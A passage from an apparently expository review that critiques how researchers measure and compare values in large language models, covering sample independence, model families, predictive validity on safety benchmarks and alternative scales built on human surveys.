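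Suppose Claude expresses "healthy boundaries" in 40 percent of conversations about relationships and in no others. If those conversations rise from 5 to 10 percent of the total, the value's overall frequency doubles from 2 to 4 percent, although the model hasn't changed. Comparing two models would therefore require calculating both profiles for the same mix of tasks.

Huang and colleagues also analysed a separate sample of conversations with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and got very similar results. This is reassuring about the method, and it suggests that much of the profile comes from working as an assistant, which different models share. A value that every model expresses equally often can't contribute to a dimension along which models differ, even if it is important.

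### How many independent models there are

The samples of 525 and 693 respondents are smaller than they look. When several rows come from the same model, a rough formula for the effective number is

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of rows, m is the number of rows per model, and ρ is the correlation between rows from the same model. Biedma and colleagues list 32 models, so m is about 16. If ρ were 0.8, their 525 respondents would be worth about 39. A higher temperature would lower ρ, but only by adding noise.

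If the effects of models and prompts simply add up, the 693 rows in Ye and colleagues' data contain only 32 + 20 = 52 independent differences, which is few for an analysis of 123 values. They wanted at least five rows per value but had fewer than four after setting half the rows aside for testing. They met this minimum by bootstrapping, which means drawing the same rows repeatedly, but the repeated rows add no information.

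The models aren't independent of each other either. Seven of the 33 are different sizes of Alibaba's Qwen1.5, and another seven are Meta's Llama 2 or its descendants. One descendant, Vicuna, was trained on users' conversations with ChatGPT, so it is also related to the GPT models in the sample. Comparisons between countries have a similar difficulty, which anthropologists call Galton's problem, because countries such as Sweden and Denmark share much of their history. The problem may be worse for models, because developers rarely disclose all their training data and some of the links between models are unknown.

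A good test would leave out one model family at a time and see whether the same dimensions reappear. Ye and colleagues tested their system on held-out rows, but these came from the same models and prompts as the rest of the data.

Training can also change the dimensions. Biedma and colleagues separately analyzed pretrained models, which have learned to continue text but haven't yet been trained further to become chatbots. These models produced 564 different terms, including "religion", "family" and "money", which fell into four groups similar to Schwartz's broad categories. Sühr and colleagues' standard would rule out comparing pretrained models with chatbots on Competence unless the scale works for both. Biedma and colleagues do compare them, and conclude that the pretrained models have no significant value orientation. It's also possible that they have one but the chatbots' scale doesn't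 measure it.

Chatbots change faster than people, so a scale calibrated on Llama 2 and GPT-4 may already need recalibrating for newer models, whereas a questionnaire for people can last decades.

### Evidence that the dimensions predict behaviour

Biedma and colleagues scored models on their dimensions using a sentence completion test with 50 openings, such as "My greatest worry is". GPT-4 rated the completions, and its ratings agreed well with human ones. The models generally scored highest on Competence, and larger models scored higher than small ones. But a completed sentence is still mostly a self-description, and the study didn't check whether models with high Competence scores were more competent at any task.

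Ye and colleagues tried to use value scores to predict which of two models was safer according to a benchmark of harmful requests. Random guessing would be right 50 percent of the time.

| Value system | Correct guesses |
|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues' five factors | 87% ± 9 |
| Schwartz's four broad categories | 81% ± 15 |
| Schwartz's ten values | 74% ± 16 |

However, they read the values from replies to the benchmark's own prompts. A refusal to explain how to build a bomb counts as safe and also looks like rule-following, so the prediction is partly based on the outcome it is supposed to predict. Schwartz's values had the same advantage, so the comparison between systems is more reliable than the 87 percent figure. But the lead over the four broad categories is small compared with the variation in the results. Measuring values in ordinary advice and using them to predict how models handle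 dangerous requests would be a more convincing test.

The five factors don't fit the held-out data well either. They scored 0.68 on the comparative fit index (CFI), where researchers usually want at least 0.90, while the two versions of Schwartz's model scored 0.56 and 0.23. On another index of fit (RMSEA), where lower is better, the five factors scored 0.12, slightly worse than the Schwartz versions at 0.10 and 0.11.

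Ye and colleagues also report that each model's profile was consistent, with an average correlation of 0.87 between two sets of prompts. They calculated this within each model, so it shows that the order of a model's values stayed much the same. If nearly all models put Social Responsibility above Risk-Taking, one model's first profile might match another model's second profile almost as closely. Comparing profiles across models would show whether they can be used to tell models apart.

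Building a test for models doesn't guarantee predictions, as Contreras's self-report questionnaire showed.

Huang and colleagues avoid the gap between self-report and behaviour because their labels come from actual replies. Rare labels such as "dominance" and "amorality" also led them to possible jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), which they passed on to Anthropic's safety teams. This practical success didn't require any dimensions. However, the labels describe existing replies, so predicting how Claude will answer a new kind of request would need a separate test.

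### What a new scale gives up

The strongest reason for keeping human questionnaires is that researchers wanted to compare models with people. There is no Swedish average for Competence, a dimension built from models' own output, so a model's score on it can't be compared with Swedes'. Likewise, a mother in Jordan can't use a chatbot's Rule-Following score to find out whether its advice will clash with her family's views.

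Researchers could give the new test to people, but they would then have to show that it works for people and that the same score means the same thing for people and models. Human tests failed to meet the equivalent requirement when given to models.

Huang and colleagues also labeled the users' values. The most common was "authenticity", at only 3.8 percent, and they conclude that people express more diverse values than Claude. But they counted only values that users stated explicitly, while Claude's could also be implied. Claude was also giving help rather than asking for it, and a human adviser might express "helpfulness" and "clarity" about as often as Claude does.

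Some researchers write new questions but keep the human dimensions. In *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements*, Negru, Lemnaru and colleagues (2026) took 281 statements from an online debating site and used language models to label what agreement with each would mean on Hofstede's dimensions. For example, American models tended to agree that unpaid internships should be banned, while Chinese models tended to disagree, and disagreement counted as higher power distance. On all six dimensions, the two American models differed from the two Chinese models in the same direction as the published scores for the two countries.

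That is suggestive, but the main comparison used only statements on which the two groups disagreed, which exaggerates the gap. Human reviewers mostly agreed with a sample of the judgements, but someone may oppose a ban on unpaid internships because she thinks it would leave students with fewer internships. CVSCALE, which measures individuals, also borrowed Hofstede's names for its scales. In both cases, the shared names don't make the scores comparable with national ones.

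*Value Portrait* uses test items drawn from real exchanges between users and models. People rated how close each item was to their own thoughts, and the researchers correlated these ratings with the same people's scores on a values test. An item counts towards benevolence if people who score higher on benevolence tend to identify with it. The 44 models tested favoured benevolence, security and self-direction over tradition, power and achievement. The correlations are better grounds for labelling the items than a language model's judgement, but because they come from people, they don't show whether models that choose one benevolence item also choose the others.

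*Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) groups individual respondents to the World Values Survey into five types by their scores on Schwartz's ten values, and treats countries as different mixtures of these types. The rarest type, the "Dynamic Challenger", makes up about 10.5 percent of respondents. Comparing a model with types of people avoids the mistake of comparing one respondent with national averages. However, respondents' scores vary continuously, so the borders between types depend partly on the method. The comparison also still requires the ten values to be coherent in models' answers.

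Johnson (2026), in *Measuring the Machine*, keeps the survey's questions but wants evaluations to report distributions of answers instead of single verdicts. Her World Values Benchmark words each question several ways, averages the model's probabilities for the possible answers, and corrects for bias towards particular options. It then compares the result with the distribution of answers in each country. Google's 2022 model PaLM was closest to Russia and Vietnam and furthest from the Netherlands on whether people would object to homosexual neighbours.

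Johnson also places PaLM on a recalculated Inglehart–Welzel map, where the usual doubts about the axes apply. Her comparisons of single questions don't depend on those axes or on any new ones. Unlike ValueLex and the five-factor system, they still compare the model with people, but they can't show whether a model's answers to different questions are related.
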